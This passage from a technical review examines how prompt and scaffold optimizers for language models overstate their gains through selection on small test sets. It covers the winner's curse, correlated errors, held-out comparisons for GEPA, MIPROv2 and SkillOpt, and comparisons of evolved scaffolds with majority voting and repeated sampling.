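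*The Random Analyst* (Biau, 2026) studies what happens when an entire search is repeated on new data. With many independent candidates, the winner's error is close to the bound, and if the number of candidates grows exponentially with the amount of data, the error never disappears. Yet repeated searches produce similar winning scores, even when they choose different candidates. In one example, 2,981 candidates all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.10. The winner's estimate averages 0.354 and varies by only 0.033 between searches, but two searches have only a 1 in 2,981 chance of choosing the same candidate. Similarly, if two teams ran the search over 50 equally good scaffolds on separate question sets, both would probably report a winner near 40%, but their agreement would not be evidence that either winner was better than 30%.

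The logarithm in the bound can be interpreted as an amount of information. Biau notes that the bound matches an earlier result by Russo and Zou, in which the bias depends on how much information the choice of winner carries about the data. A developer who chooses a scaffold before seeing any scores uses no information from the test, so the scaffold's score has no selection bias. Choosing by score among $K$ equally likely winners uses $\ln K$ units of information, which gives the same bound.

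A similar argument applies to evolutionary search, where earlier results affect which candidates the search tries later. *Evolutionary Pre-Prompt Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (Videau, Leite and colleagues, 2024) uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose worked examples for a prompt. In each of $b$ rounds, the program compares $k$ prompts on the training questions and passes only the identity of the best one to the optimizer. With the random seed fixed, each round has $k$ possible outcomes, so the search can end in at most $k^b$ different prompts, however many prompts are possible.

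For one fixed prompt, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its score on $n$ questions is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ to $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Adding up this chance over all $k^b$ possible prompts shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the returned prompt's score is wrong by no more than

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{b\ln k + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

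For 50 rounds with two prompts each, 400 questions and 95% confidence, the bound is 22 points. If the program drew 50 prompts at random and kept the best, $\ln 50$ would replace $50\ln 2$, and the bound would be 9.7 points. The evolutionary bound is larger because each comparison changes which prompts the search tries next, so the calculation has to cover every path the search could have taken. Videau and colleagues point out that random search usually finds weaker prompts, so its smaller bound doesn't make it the better method.

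These numbers are worst-case limits, not estimates of the error, and they depend on the optimizer receiving very little feedback. GEPA uses the result on every selection task to choose parents. With $n$ pass-or-fail tasks, each candidate has $2^n$ possible sets of results, and the same counting argument gives a bound of over 100 points after only three candidates. GEPA's actual error may be much smaller, but this argument gives no useful limit on the error for methods that use detailed feedback.

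### When candidates resemble one another

The 50 scaffolds were tested on separate questions, so their errors were independent. In practice, candidates usually share one selection set, and many are rewrites of one another, so they tend to get lucky on the same questions. If all 50 were identical copies that always gave the same answers, their scores would be equal and choosing the highest would add no bias.

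If the errors are normal and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the winner's expected excess is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times what it would be with independent errors, because error shared by all candidates doesn't affect which one wins. The effective number of candidates is the number of independent candidates that would produce the same expected excess.

| Correlation between errors | Winner's excess among 50 equal scaffolds | Effective number of candidates |
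|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.3 points | 50 |
| 0.5 | 7.3 points | 11 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 points | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Correlated errors also make it easier to find a candidate that is really better. If true accuracies vary by 3 points, as before, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the winner's measured lead falls from 12.3 to 9.9 points, but its true lead rises from 3.7 to 4.6.

Viakhirev and colleagues tested eight configurations of one 7-billion-parameter model on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, to measure the effect of scoring them on shared questions. The configurations differed in how randomly the model sampled its answers, whether the prompt contained worked examples, and whether it asked for a chain of thought. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the winner's score was on average 3.1 points above the true accuracy of the best configuration. When the 64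 questions were instead divided among the configurations, eight to each, the excess was 18.9 points.

Correlation explains only part of this sixfold difference. With an eighth of the questions, each score has a standard error 2.8 times as large. Leaving out differences in true quality, the expected largest error was 4.7 times as large with separate questions. Correlation therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.7, and the smaller question sets account for the rest.

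For other error distributions, correlated errors can bias the winning score more than independent ones. Viakhirev and colleagues prove that, for a given total variance, the largest possible bias is higher when errors can have any zero or positive correlation than when they are independent. With 50 scaffolds and a standard error of 4.6 points, the limit is about 32 points, compared with 23 for independent errors. Reaching the higher limit takes an artificial case in which only one randomly chosen candidate is lucky at a time. In their tests, the expected largest error with shared questions was typically only 37% of its limit.

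An unreviewed preprint from August 2026, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection*, estimates the effective number for real pools of prompts, using three text-classification tasks and two small language models. By two different estimates, pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like 1.5 to 3.5 independent draws. Such a low effective number implies less bias than the same number of independent candidates would have, as does the preprint's finding that a correction based on the full number of candidates removes far too much. Yet the preprint describes real pools as having more bias than independent candidates.

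The preprint's figures are also hard to reconcile. The largest bias it reports is 8.8 percentage points, for 100 prompts and 100 questions. The standard error of a score on 100 questions is at most 5 points, so a bias that large would normally require about 16 independent draws. The finding that related prompts behave like a much smaller pool is plausible, but the reported range of 1.5 to 3.5 needs confirmation.

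Prompts that a language model wrote from examples, as in APE, were the least varied. Their effective number was 2% to 4% of their actual number, compared with 14% to 24% for handwritten prompts and for mutations and paraphrases. Group size may explain some of this difference. An effective number can't be less than one, so seven identical prompts would still come to 14%.

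## How much prompt optimizers overstate their gains

The formulas for the winner's curse need figures that a developer rarely has, such as how much the candidates really differ, and many assume new questions in every round. Hu and Tang measured the error directly by running several kinds of prompt search and scoring the results on 600 questions that the searches never used for selection.

### Twenty rounds of rewriting

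In the main experiments, a small Qwen model answers questions and also rewrites its own instruction. The instruction starts as one short sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each round, or generation, the model reads the current instruction, a description of the task and four of its mistakes, and writes four new instructions. The program scores these on the selection set and adopts the best one if it scores higher than the current instruction. A run lasts 20 generations, and the selection questions stay the same throughout.

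In Hu and Tang's early runs, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round helped, and the average later rewrite lowered held-out accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. First-round rewrites could do much better. On TREC, all of those written by the 7-billion-parameter model helped, by 4.9 points on average. These figures changed little when a 14-billion-parameter model wrote the instructions for a smaller one.

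To find out how much of a winner's lead was luck, they randomly split the 600 questions into a small part and a large part. They picked each generation's best rewrite on the small part and measured it again on the large one. With 16 questions in the small part, only 1% to 51% of the winner's lead over the average rewrite was real. Their selection model predicted the real share with an average error of about 6 percentage points across all the sizes they tried, though its inputs came from the same runs.

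Before the first run of the main study, the researchers fixed five hypotheses in their own dated plan. They tested greedy searches with 16, 64 and 256 selection questions on four combinations of model and task, with eight runs of each. The mistakes shown to the model came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. In the table, the real gain is the improvement on the held-out questions, and the inflation is for the final instruction, both in percentage points.

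| Model and task | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions | Inflation, 16 questions | Inflation, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four rows and narrowly missed significance on Banking77. On that task, the searches with 16 questions raised the logged score by an average of 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly, so a developer who read only the log would have thought the search had worked.

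The larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, though it required 16 times as many evaluations. The real gain was 10.5 points higher with the 1.5B model and 6.4 points higher with the 7B model, and the larger set did better in 15 of 16 pairs of runs. On GSM8K, the difference of 1.6 points could easily be due to chance, because an unchanged instruction scored anywhere from 61.0% to 64.3% in different runs. More accurate scoring can't help much if the model rarely writes an instruction worth choosing.

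The TREC gains can be compared with those from a handwritten instruction, in which Hu and Tang defined the task's 50 labels in 141 words. It raised the 7B model from 37.2% to 54.5%, a slightly smaller gain than the searches with 256 questions produced. With the 1.5B model, the handwritten definitions added less than a point, while the searches added 24 points.

### Results that did not replicate

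In the main study, selecting on 16 questions led to an average loss of only 0.6 points, and four of the eight runs lost accuracy. Early runs had suggested a larger loss. On Banking77, three greedy searches with the 1.5B model ended an average of 5.4 points below the starting sentence on held-out questions, though this loss was not statistically significant. It resembled the decline that the selection model predicts when every rewrite is harmful, and *PACE*, another 2026 paper on small Qwen models, had reported similar losses.

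The main study supports the narrower conclusion that, on Banking77, the search wasted computation and showed gains that were not real, but did little harm to the prompt. The stricter acceptance rules that Hu and Tang had planned to test also did not improve the final prompts over whole runs.

They also found 12 TREC questions that appeared word for word in both the held-out set and the search pool. This affected at most two of the 600 held-out questions in any run, and removing all 12 did not change the conclusions.

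### Starting from a good prompt

Most developers don't start with a single vague sentence, so Hu and Tang repeated the experiment with the newer Qwen3.5-4B from two starting points. From the one-sentence start, the model gained 37 to 39 points on TREC regardless of the selection set's size, and about all of that gain came in the first generation. They then restarted the search from an instruction that an earlier run had produced, which removed this easy first improvement.

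With 16 selection questions, the average reported gain on TREC was 14.8 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points. On Banking77, the reported gain was 11.7 points and the held-out gain was 0.2. With 256 questions, the reported gains were 6.0 points on TREC and 3.6 on Banking77, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0. These averages cover eight runs. Hu and Tang added four of them after seeing the results of the first four, so they treat the combined significance tests as exploratory. The overstatement is large in both sets of four runs, but there is weaker evidence that selecting with 256 questions produced better prompts than selecting with 16.

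This experiment is closer to ordinary use than the one that started from a single sentence. When an instruction is already good, little real improvement is left, but luck affects a score on 16 questions as much as before, so almost all of the reported gain can be luck.

### GEPA's and MIPROv2's own scores

Hu and Tang ran the two published optimizers with Qwen3.5-4B answering the questions and Qwen3.8-27B writing the prompts. The table compares the gain on the selection set with the gain on the 600 held-out questions, in points, averaged over five runs. GEPA had a budget of 1,000 rollouts.

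| Optimizer and task | 16 questions: selection gain | 16 questions: real gain | 256 questions: selection gain | 256 questions: real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The selection gains are the internal scores that the optimizers use to choose which prompt to return. Agrawal and colleagues measured GEPA's published results on separate test sets, so the table gives no reason to doubt them. However, it does give developers a reason not to quote the validation score printed at the end of their own runs.

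About half of GEPA's 38.8-point gain on TREC was real, and about 19 points is still a large improvement. Almost none of its 18.8-point gain on Banking77 was real. On GSM8K, the model already solved 95% of the problems, so GEPA had little to improve.

Some of the overstatement comes from chance error in the starting prompt's score, since one answer in a set of 16 questions changes the score by 6.25 points. On TREC, the starting prompt scored about 5.5 points below its held-out accuracy on these small sets, which made every later prompt look better by comparison. The returned prompt's score was 14.1 points too high, and the two errors add up to the 19.6-point overstatement. On Banking77, the starting prompt's score was about 7 points too high, so the gain was overstated by less than the final score, which was 24.6 points too high.

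Longer searches did not close the gap between selection gains and real gains. With 16 questions and 2,250 rollouts, GEPA's selection gains rose to 45.0 points on TREC and 22.5 on Banking77, but the real gains were only 18.5 and 3.7. When GEPA started from its own best earlier prompt, the reported gain was 25.0 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

The formula for the winner's excess underestimates these errors. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted value. Hu and Tang point out that GEPA also uses scores on the selection set to choose parents, so later candidates can inherit luck that the formula doesn't count.

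### Why more selection questions did not help GEPA

Using 256 selection questions instead of 16 made GEPA's scores far more accurate, but its prompts were no better on held-out questions. Hu and Tang attribute this to the fixed budget of 1,000 rollouts, which allows fewer candidates when each is tested on more questions. The model wrote about 40 new prompts per run with 16 selection questions and only three to five with 256.

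The two versions of the search also fell short in different ways. On TREC with 16 questions, the returned prompt was 4.9 points worse than the best prompt Hu and Tang found in the pool. With 256 questions, it was only 0.2 points worse, but the pool held just three programs. The 4.9-point gap is itself partly a winner's curse, because Hu and Tang picked the best prompt by its held-out score. But they scored only part of the larger pool, so it may have contained still better prompts.

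MIPROv2 fits this explanation, because the larger set doubled its real gain on TREC while its list of instructions stayed the same, though at 16 times the cost. With 16 questions, up to nine instructions tied for the top score in some runs, and MIPROv2 kept the first one, which was the starting prompt.

But Hu and Tang did not test the explanation separately for GEPA, and the TREC results suggest another. GEPA's first three programs may already have achieved most of the possible gain, leaving little room for improvement from more candidates or more accurate scores. Even with 4,000 rollouts, the real gain on TREC was 18.1 points with 256 questions and 21.6 with 64.

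In all these experiments, models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters answered the questions, and models of at most 27 billion wrote the prompts. The tasks were sorting short texts and solving school arithmetic problems. Each task had one instruction to edit and answers that a program could check exactly. The results don't show how large the error is for an agent that takes hundreds of steps. An agent's success also varies more from run to run, and more noise means a larger winner's curse if the candidates' real differences are the same.

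### GEPA and SkillOpt on larger models

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested two optimizers, GEPA and SkillOpt, on larger models that reason before they answer. SkillOpt edits a skill, which is a file of instructions that the model reads before each task. It makes a few small changes at a time and keeps them only if the skill's selection score beats the best so far.

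The models were Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters but uses 13 billion at a time. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the new prompts and skills. The selection sets had 100 questions each, except SkillOpt's set for mathematics, which had 50. The held-out sets had 500 questions from HotpotQA and 250 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The last column gives the change from a one-line prompt.

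| Model | Task | Optimizer | Gain on the selection set | Change on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | HotpotQA | GEPA | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek | HotpotQA | SkillOpt | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| DeepSeek | MATH-500 | GEPA | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek | MATH-500 | SkillOpt | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen | HotpotQA | GEPA | 0 (kept the original prompt) | 0 |
| Qwen | HotpotQA | SkillOpt | 15.6 | −3.2 |
| Qwen | MATH-500 | GEPA | 5.1 | 7.6 |
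| Qwen | MATH-500 | SkillOpt | 6.0 | 3.6 |

GEPA's gains on the selection set use a score that also rewards correct format and completed calls, so only their direction can be compared with the last column. Both of its gains on mathematics held up. Neither optimizer improved on the one-line prompt for HotpotQA, where both models already scored about 82%. This doesn't contradict GEPA's published gains on HotpotQA, because Agrawal and colleagues' system had to search Wikipedia, whereas here each question came with the paragraphs needed to answer it.

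For the DeepSeek runs, Giummarra and colleagues estimated how large a gain luck alone would produce. They took the difference in score between the chosen and original prompts on each question, subtracted the average difference, and flipped the signs at random to simulate a candidate no better than the original. They drew as many such candidates as the optimizer had tested, kept the best, and repeated this 20,000 times. For SkillOpt on mathematics, the typical best gain was 6.2 points, so luck could account for the observed gain of 6.0. For GEPA on mathematics, the observed gain was also 6.0, but the typical best gain in the simulations was 1.9 and only 5% exceeded 4.9. Of the four DeepSeek gains, GEPA's on mathematics was the only one larger than luck would easily explain, and the only one that clearly persisted on new questions. Because the simulation treats candidates as unrelated, Giummarra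 and colleagues recommend it as a diagnostic, not as a rule for accepting prompts.

SkillOpt's worst result came from the one edit it accepted for DeepSeek on HotpotQA, which told the model to include qualifying phrases, as in "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211". This matched the reference answer on a few selection questions but usually made answers too long for the scoring program. SkillOpt accepted the edit based on a gain of 0.8 points on 100 questions.

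The 15.6-point gain that turned into a loss is harder to interpret. SkillOpt's selection score began at 62.0%, about 20 points below the one-line prompt's held-out score. Luck can't plausibly explain a difference that large on 100 questions, so the two scores were probably measured under different conditions. The selection gain also compares the final skill with a minimal starting skill, while the held-out change compares it with no skill. The reversal shows that a large selection gain can accompany worse answers, but not that the winner's curse caused the whole discrepancy.

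Even a gain that holds up on new questions may not mean better reasoning. On DeepSeek's 250 mathematics problems, GEPA's prompt corrected 18 answers and spoiled 4. In 12 of the 18 cases, the original prompt had produced no usable answer before the output limit. In the other 6, the original answer was mathematically right, but the scoring program rejected its format. Giummarra and colleagues found no case where the new prompt fixed a demonstrable mathematical error. The improvement is still useful for anyone who needs complete answers in a fixed format.

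The main results include only one search for each combination of model, task and optimizer, and the outcome can vary between runs. In an earlier full run on Qwen, which had more technical failures, SkillOpt lowered the HotpotQA score by 0.3 points, compared with 3.2 in the main results.

### Unstable gains in other self-improving systems

*Phantom Gains* (August 2026) audits methods that train a model's weights on its own output rather than searching over prompts. It compares their gains with a measured null, the result expected when nothing has improved. According to Hu and Tang, it shows that such gains can be artifacts of the evaluation. One of the audit's own results, on refusals outside the training subject, did not reproduce when the test was repeated. The study supports the general worry about small measured gains, but its figures don't apply to prompt optimizers because weight training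 has other sources of error.

*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) re-tests two methods in which an agent works through a series of tasks, keeping written notes for later ones. The study repeats the whole learning process several times and shuffles the tasks. In shuffled order, performance fell by 4.5% instead of rising by the expected 1.5%. An agent can depend on task order without choosing among competing candidates, so the winner's curse isn't needed to explain this drop. For example, notes from an easy task may help with a harder one only if the easy task comes first. The study's tentative explanation is that the tasks and environments leave too much unspecified. It also finds that the learning loop can amplify the ordinary noise in an agent's scores, so a single run is weak evidence even when the tasks are new.

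### Overfitting to exact wording

An optimized prompt can have an accurate score and still depend on its exact wording. Wan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Magic Words*, call this textual sharpness. If $L(p)$ is the error rate of prompt $p$, and $B(p, \rho)$ is the set of prompts that differ from it in meaning by at most $\rho$, they measure the worst error rate among these neighbours:

$$L_S(p, \rho) = \max_{p' \in B(p, \rho)} L(p').$$

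A prompt is sharp if $L_S$ is much higher than $L(p)$. In a hypothetical example from the paper, "Count the items below" scores well but fails when rephrased, while "List the items one by one and count them" works in many phrasings.

Testing a prompt on new questions reveals the winner's curse but not sharpness, because the wording stays the same. Sharpness does harm only if someone changes the prompt after testing it, for example by tidying the text, translating it or merging it into a longer prompt.

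Wan and colleagues' optimizer, TARE, searches for prompts that still work well when rephrased. In each round, a language model writes three paraphrases of the current prompt, and the program finds the one that does worst on a small batch of questions. The model then revises the prompt using feedback on that failure. TARE ranks versions by how well their worst paraphrase does, and checks the change on separate validation questions. TARE matched or beat TextGrad, an optimizer that revises prompts from written criticism, in all 40 comparisons, which covered five models, four tasks and two choices of model to write the prompts. Its lead on GSM8K was at most 2.6 points.

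These results show that TARE finds good prompts, but they are weak evidence about how common sharpness is. The 40 comparisons test the final prompts only as written, so they don't show how much accuracy a prompt from another optimizer would lose after rephrasing. The search for the worst paraphrase can also exaggerate sharpness, because the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low. If three paraphrases each solve 80% of all questions, and their successes are independent, the lowest of their scores on one of TARE's three-question batches averages only 61%. To find out whether her final prompt is sharp, a developer would have to score the paraphrases on many more questions, then score the worst one again on new questions.

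## Whether evolved scaffolds beat simpler methods

A scaffold search runs an agent hundreds or thousands of times, and part of its gain may come from the extra attempts rather than from a better scaffold. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time will solve it at least once in five independent attempts 83% of the time. If a test program can recognize the success, the developer gets that result without changing the scaffold. A fair comparison therefore gives the original scaffold the same budget as the search. The agent can use that budget for test-time scaling, either through parallel sampling, where it makes independent attempts and a vote, a judge or a test picks one, or through sequential refinement, where it revises its last attempt.

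The comparison also needs tasks that the search did not use. Otherwise the winning scaffold's score is inflated by the luck that helped it win, and the scaffold may contain facts about the test tasks.

"The same budget" is harder to define than it looks, because the two approaches pay at different times. A search is expensive once, and afterwards the scaffold needs one attempt per task. Parallel sampling needs several attempts on every task, forever. If the search costs $C$, an attempt costs $a$, and sampling uses $k$ attempts per task, the search becomes the cheaper option after

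$$N = \frac{C}{(k-1)\,a}$$

tasks, provided both reach the same success rate and the new scaffold costs no more to run. At the prices in *Beneath the Surface*, $0.77 per attempt and $723 to $1,629 per search, a search would become cheaper than five attempts per task after about 235 to 529 tasks. A search that only ties with repeated sampling can therefore still be worthwhile, but only if its gains carry over to new tasks.

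### Fifty random scaffolds and a majority vote

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared Meta Agent Search and ShinkaEvolve with random sampling, a much simpler method. A language model writes 50 scaffolds without seeing any earlier ones, and the program keeps the one that scores highest. Meta Agent Search could evaluate up to 90 scaffolds and ShinkaEvolve about 60, so random sampling had no advantage in budget.

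The scaffolds answered questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, using the small model GPT-4.1 nano and at most ten model calls per question. The selection set was the 30 questions from 2024, with three attempts at each, and the test set was the 2025 competition. Gideoni and colleagues also wrote two scaffolds by hand. One takes a majority vote over five answers to each question, and the other over ten.

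All three searched scaffolds, including the randomly sampled one, scored more than 10 points lower on the test than on the selection set. The two hand-written votes fell by about 5 points, which is probably how much harder the 2025 questions were. Both votes beat all three searched scaffolds on the test.

Gideoni and colleagues then ran the winners ten times on each set of questions. The winners' scores fell even on the 2024 questions used to select them, so some of their original lead came from luck in the model's answers. Based on these runs, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of outscoring the randomly sampled one in a single run. Random sampling with a more careful scoring procedure found a scaffold that did about as well as the ten-way vote. Good scaffolds were evidently among the candidates, but the usual scoring had failed to pick them.

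The experiment covers one small model and 30 test questions, and voting suits competition mathematics because every answer is a single number. Different language models also wrote the scaffolds for the different methods, so the test doesn't isolate the search algorithm. Risi works at Sakana AI, which published ShinkaEvolve, and Gideoni did part of the work there as an intern, so any interest the researchers had ran against their result.

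*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* tests the algorithm more cleanly by varying only what the meta-agent could read before writing the next agent. In the original Meta Agent Search, it read every earlier design. In a second version, it read only the seven hand-written agents that start the archive, so it could not learn from the agents it had written. In a third, it read the seven best agents so far. The table gives test scores, averaged over three searches.

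| Test | Best hand-written agent | Reads all designs | Reads only the hand-written ones | Reads the seven best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| Mathematics in several languages | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| Mixed subjects | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The meta-agent did worse when it read the whole archive than when it ignored its earlier designs. Most of that difference comes from mathematics, where scores also varied a lot between searches. Showing it only the best designs removed the disadvantage but wasn't clearly better than ignoring all earlier designs. All the searches beat the hand-written agents on average, so trying many scaffolds helped, but the evidence that later scaffolds benefit from earlier ones is much weaker.

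The same study calculated when a search pays for itself. The new agents cost more per question than the hand-written ones, so the break-even point depends on the cost per correct answer. The new agents became cheaper only on the reading and mixed-subject questions, after about 15,000 questions, and only when the meta-agent did not use its earlier designs. On the other two datasets, the gain in accuracy was too small to make up for the higher running cost, however many questions were run.

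### When the scores are exact

Noisy scores can hide a real difference between search methods, so Gideoni and colleagues also compared them on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, where a program checks each solution exactly. They added a second simple method, which shows the model three earlier programs chosen at random, regardless of score, from those that ran without errors. Each method could spend $20 on Gemini 2.5 models.

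This second method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and plain random sampling did so on four. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so the exact counts could easily change. AlphaEvolve's published results were sometimes far better than the other methods'. In eleven dimensions, it arranged 593 equal spheres so that all of them touch a central one, while the other methods reached between 402 and 438. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance.

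The search space affected results more than the search method did. One problem asks for a function that makes a certain constant as small as possible. AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521 by adjusting a few coefficients of a formula, and all three methods reached 0.3521 with the same formula. After Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the formula by hand to allow more terms and avoid rounding problems, all three reached 0.3482. Narrowing the search space made results worse. In the circle-packing problem, all three methods stopped at 2.514 when no circle could have a radius above 0.1, compared with about 2.63 without the limit.

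Hints in the prompt can also make a search algorithm look better than it is. ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing prompt contains expert advice on where to place large circles and how to optimize them. ShinkaEvolve found its record packing in all three runs with that advice, but in one of three with a plain description of the problem. The two simple methods found slightly worse packings with the hints than without them, perhaps because the hints address mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make.

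The simple methods also did well in two other fields. In ten machine-learning competitions with a limit of 24 hours each, the simple method that shows the model earlier programs beat AIDE, a search method built for such competitions, in six. Plain random sampling matched or beat AIDE in only two, so building on earlier work does seem to help here. On ten optimization problems with 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

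The method that shows the model random earlier programs is a basic form of evolution in which new programs build on earlier ones, but better programs are no more likely to be chosen as parents. Its results are therefore stronger evidence against elaborate rules for choosing parents and maintaining archives than against revising earlier programs.

### Terminal-Bench with five attempts per task

Wang and colleagues made the comparison for agents that work at a command line. Every method started from the same minimal scaffold and was allowed five attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. They used AHE for the search and switched off its component that looks up existing scaffolds for the benchmark. They also tried revising the scaffold separately for each task. The scores are averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, with two runs of each.

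| Method | Without tests | With tests, single result | With tests, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| One evolved scaffold for all tasks | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| A scaffold revised for each task | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

In the first column, the agent never learns whether it has solved a task. Parallel sampling, in which the model picks the best of its own attempts, helped all three models. The evolved scaffold did slightly worse than the original on average, and with GPT-5.4 it lowered the score from 75.3% to 69.7%. Without test results, the search cannot distinguish good edits from bad ones, so it returns the last version.

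In the other two columns, each method's successful attempts are identified using the benchmark's own tests. The middle column favours parallel sampling, because the tests pick the best of its five attempts but do not do the same for the evolved scaffold. This is also why parallel sampling has the same score in both columns. The last column is more even, since every method gets credit for any success, and the gap between parallel sampling and the evolved scaffold shrinks from 12.3 points to 3.0. If one run of an agent has a standard deviation of about 3 points, as in *Beneath the Surface*, differences of less than 3.5 points between these averages could easily be chance. So the search did not beat repeated attempts, but the evidence that it did worse is strong only in the first column.

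A developer can't use the last two columns as a forecast, because real tasks rarely come with a complete set of tests. Wang and colleagues also left out the cost of writing the edits, which slightly favours the search.

Five rounds is a short search. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80, and in *Evo-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models improve scaffolds, scores for Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 kept rising as the search went from 10 to 20 rounds. But *Evo-Bench* compared long searches with shorter ones, and repeated attempts might have achieved as much in the extra hours. When Wang and colleagues doubled the budget to ten with Claude Opus 4.6, the evolved scaffold solved 86.5% of tasks at least once, compared with 88.7% for parallel sampling, 93.1% for sequential refinement and 94.4% for revising the scaffold for each task.

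### The same scaffold on 34 new tasks

None of this would matter much if the evolved scaffold helped with later tasks, since the search is meant to produce a reusable improvement. Wang and colleagues tested this by running AHE on their split of 45 training, 10 selection and 34 held-out tasks. The average held-out score was 63.2% both before and after the search. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

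Although the average difference was exactly zero, the experiment could have missed a real gain of 5 points. With 34 tasks, three models and two runs each, chance variation between runs alone gives the difference a standard error of roughly 3 points. The selection set was also so small that one task changed a scaffold's score by 10 points, so AHE may have produced a better scaffold that the program didn't select.

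Wang and colleagues think the edits were memorized fixes for particular tasks. That fits the scaffolds they revised task by task. For a task that involved building a compiler, the revised scaffold specified the exact version of a program to install first. But they describe most of the shared scaffold's edits as general rules, such as copying fragile files before changing them and producing some output before time runs out. These rules may have failed to help because the models already followed them when it mattered. The remaining unsolved tasks mostly needed specialized reasoning that no scaffold supplied.

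*Harness-Delta Attribution* found much clearer cases of memorization. It examined the gains that three scaffold search methods made on their own search tasks, across 25 combinations of method, model and benchmark. In the 21 with a statistically significant gain, benchmark-specific shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain on average. Giving the original scaffold the winner's computing budget reproduced another 14%. The most extreme cases came from ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out chores described in text. For the two smallest models, the winning scaffold was an ordinary program with a table of where household objects usually are, and it solved every search task without calling the language model.

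The real improvement is at most the remaining 32% of the gain, since some shortcuts may have gone unnoticed and some of the gain may be luck. For example, shortcuts and extra computation explained none of the gains of two winning scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, yet both did worse on held-out tasks than the scaffold they started from.

### Revising the scaffold during a game

Wang and colleagues got the opposite result on long games. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra played the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3 with a limit of 2,000 moves per game. Scores depend on which levels a player completes and how many moves it needs compared with a human. All the agents in the table used VISTA, a scaffold designed for these games.

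| What the agent could revise while playing | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the scaffold, only its strategy | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Its notes | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Its notes, skills, tools and automatic rules | 77.5 | 38.2 |

The last row is about 80% higher than the first for both models. Full revision beat the fixed scaffold on 19 of the 25 games with Claude and on 18 with GPT-5.6 Terra, so the gain doesn't depend on a few lucky games.

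One game requires the player to match small symbols. When GPT-5.6 Terra could revise only its notes, it got the symbols' size wrong, tried combinations one after another, and was still on the second of six levels after 1,415 moves. When it could write tools, it wrote one that read each symbol from the image pixel by pixel and another that checked whether two symbols matched after rotation or reflection. It then finished the game in 256 moves.

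The methods in this experiment get the same number of moves but not the same amount of computation. Writing and running a tool uses no moves, and Claude ran its own tools about 132 times per game. The notes-only version also gave the agent no way to analyse the image with a program. Some of the gain may therefore come from writing and running code, which a fixed scaffold could also allow. Wang and colleagues' second set of games, from the EdgeBench benchmark, has a stricter limit. The agent writes programs that play five complex computer games, and both methods get 12 hours, including time spent editing the scaffold. Revising the scaffold raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. Revision did better in seven of the ten comparisons.

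These gains show that the agent could usefully adapt the scaffold to a particular game, but not that the changes would help in another. The agent revised the scaffold during each scored game and started the next game with the original. Many of its tools were too specialized to reuse. For the symbol game, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote 17 tools, roughly one for each level's layout. Some of what it learned, such as the rule about rotation, carried over to later levels of the same game. Testing transfer between games would require freezing the scaffold after one group of games and using it to play a different group.

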